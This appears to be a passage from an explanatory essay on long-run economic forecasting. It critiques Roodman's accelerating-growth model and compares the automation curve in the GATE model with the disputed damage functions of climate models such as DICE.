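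In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues mentioned this prediction in October, a month before the date, which has now passed with the population still finite. Population growth began to slow in the late 1960s as families had fewer children, and the earlier population data could not have shown that this was about to happen.

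Roodman knew this history, and he treated infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, which could mean collapse as well as explosion. He showed that an equation with constant growth fits the very long record badly and one with accelerating growth fits it much better, so steady growth of 2 or 3 percent isn't inevitable. He also used the shocks to measure how surprising each period was. Growth was faster than the fitted equation predicted in the nineteenth century and slower in recent decades.

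That recent shortfall is the main problem with using 2047 as a forecast. In Roodman's equation, expected growth depends on the size of the economy, not on its recent growth. If growth rises with the square root of output, an economy 28 years from infinite output should be growing by about 7 percent a year, more than twice the actual rate in 2019. The equation attributes the gap to random bad luck, so expected growth returns to the higher rate immediately. Davidson's explanation, that higher output no longer leads to faster population growth now that families are richer, is a reason to expect the gap to last.

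The ancient data are also weak. For most of the period nobody measured output, so historians multiply rough population estimates by an income close to subsistence. The fit to early history is therefore largely a fit to population, which doesn't show how an economy behaves when machines do the work. Roodman's model contains no AI, so it can't predict when automation will happen or whether it would restart the acceleration. The model does make it harder to dismiss explosive growth merely because it would be unusual.

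### The precedent of climate models

GATE's full title includes the term "integrated assessment model", which comes from climate economics. Such models link economic growth to emissions, emissions to temperature, and temperature back to economic losses. The best known is DICE, by William Nordhaus. Climate economists have argued for years over how far to trust a long-run model when one of its central functions is a guess.

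In DICE that function gives the share of output lost at each level of warming. Nordhaus made the loss rise roughly with the square of the temperature. Martin Weitzman proposed a steeper function that gives almost the same losses at temperatures for which there is any evidence:

| Warming | Loss of output, squared function | Loss of output, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
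| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |

Robert Pindyck of MIT attacked economic models of climate change in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He argued that modellers had made up their damage functions without theory or data, and that they could get almost any answer by choosing these functions and the discount rate. He also argued that the equations made the answer look more precise than it was. He preferred to ask experts how likely a catastrophe was and how bad it would be, and to base policy on a simple calculation from their replies.

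Other economists accepted much of this criticism but rejected the proposed remedy. In a 2017 exchange with Pindyck, John Weyant defended the models as a way to work out the implications of stated assumptions. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued that governments have to put some value on emissions, and that it was sensible to improve the models. Experts who are asked for an estimate must also assume some relationship between warming and losses, but nobody can inspect that assumption.

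The dispute led to better evidence. Researchers compared harvests, deaths and energy use in hot and cool years and places, and estimated damages from the differences. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency replaced the old damage functions with ones based on this kind of work. Its central estimate of the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from an interim figure of $51 to $190, partly because it also lowered the discount rate. Estimates of losses at 6 degrees of warming are still largely guesses, because no modern economy has experienced that much warming.

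GATE's automation curve has the same weakness as the old damage functions, and researchers could begin to fix it in a similar way. They could give AI systems trained with very different amounts of compute the same representative sample of paid work, and record what share each system can do. The sample would have to include nursing, plumbing and management in proportion to their share of the economy, so software tests alone wouldn't be enough. The results would show whether the lower part of the curve is roughly straight and whether it has already started to rise. The upper part would remain a guess until someone builds systems that can do most of the work in the sample.
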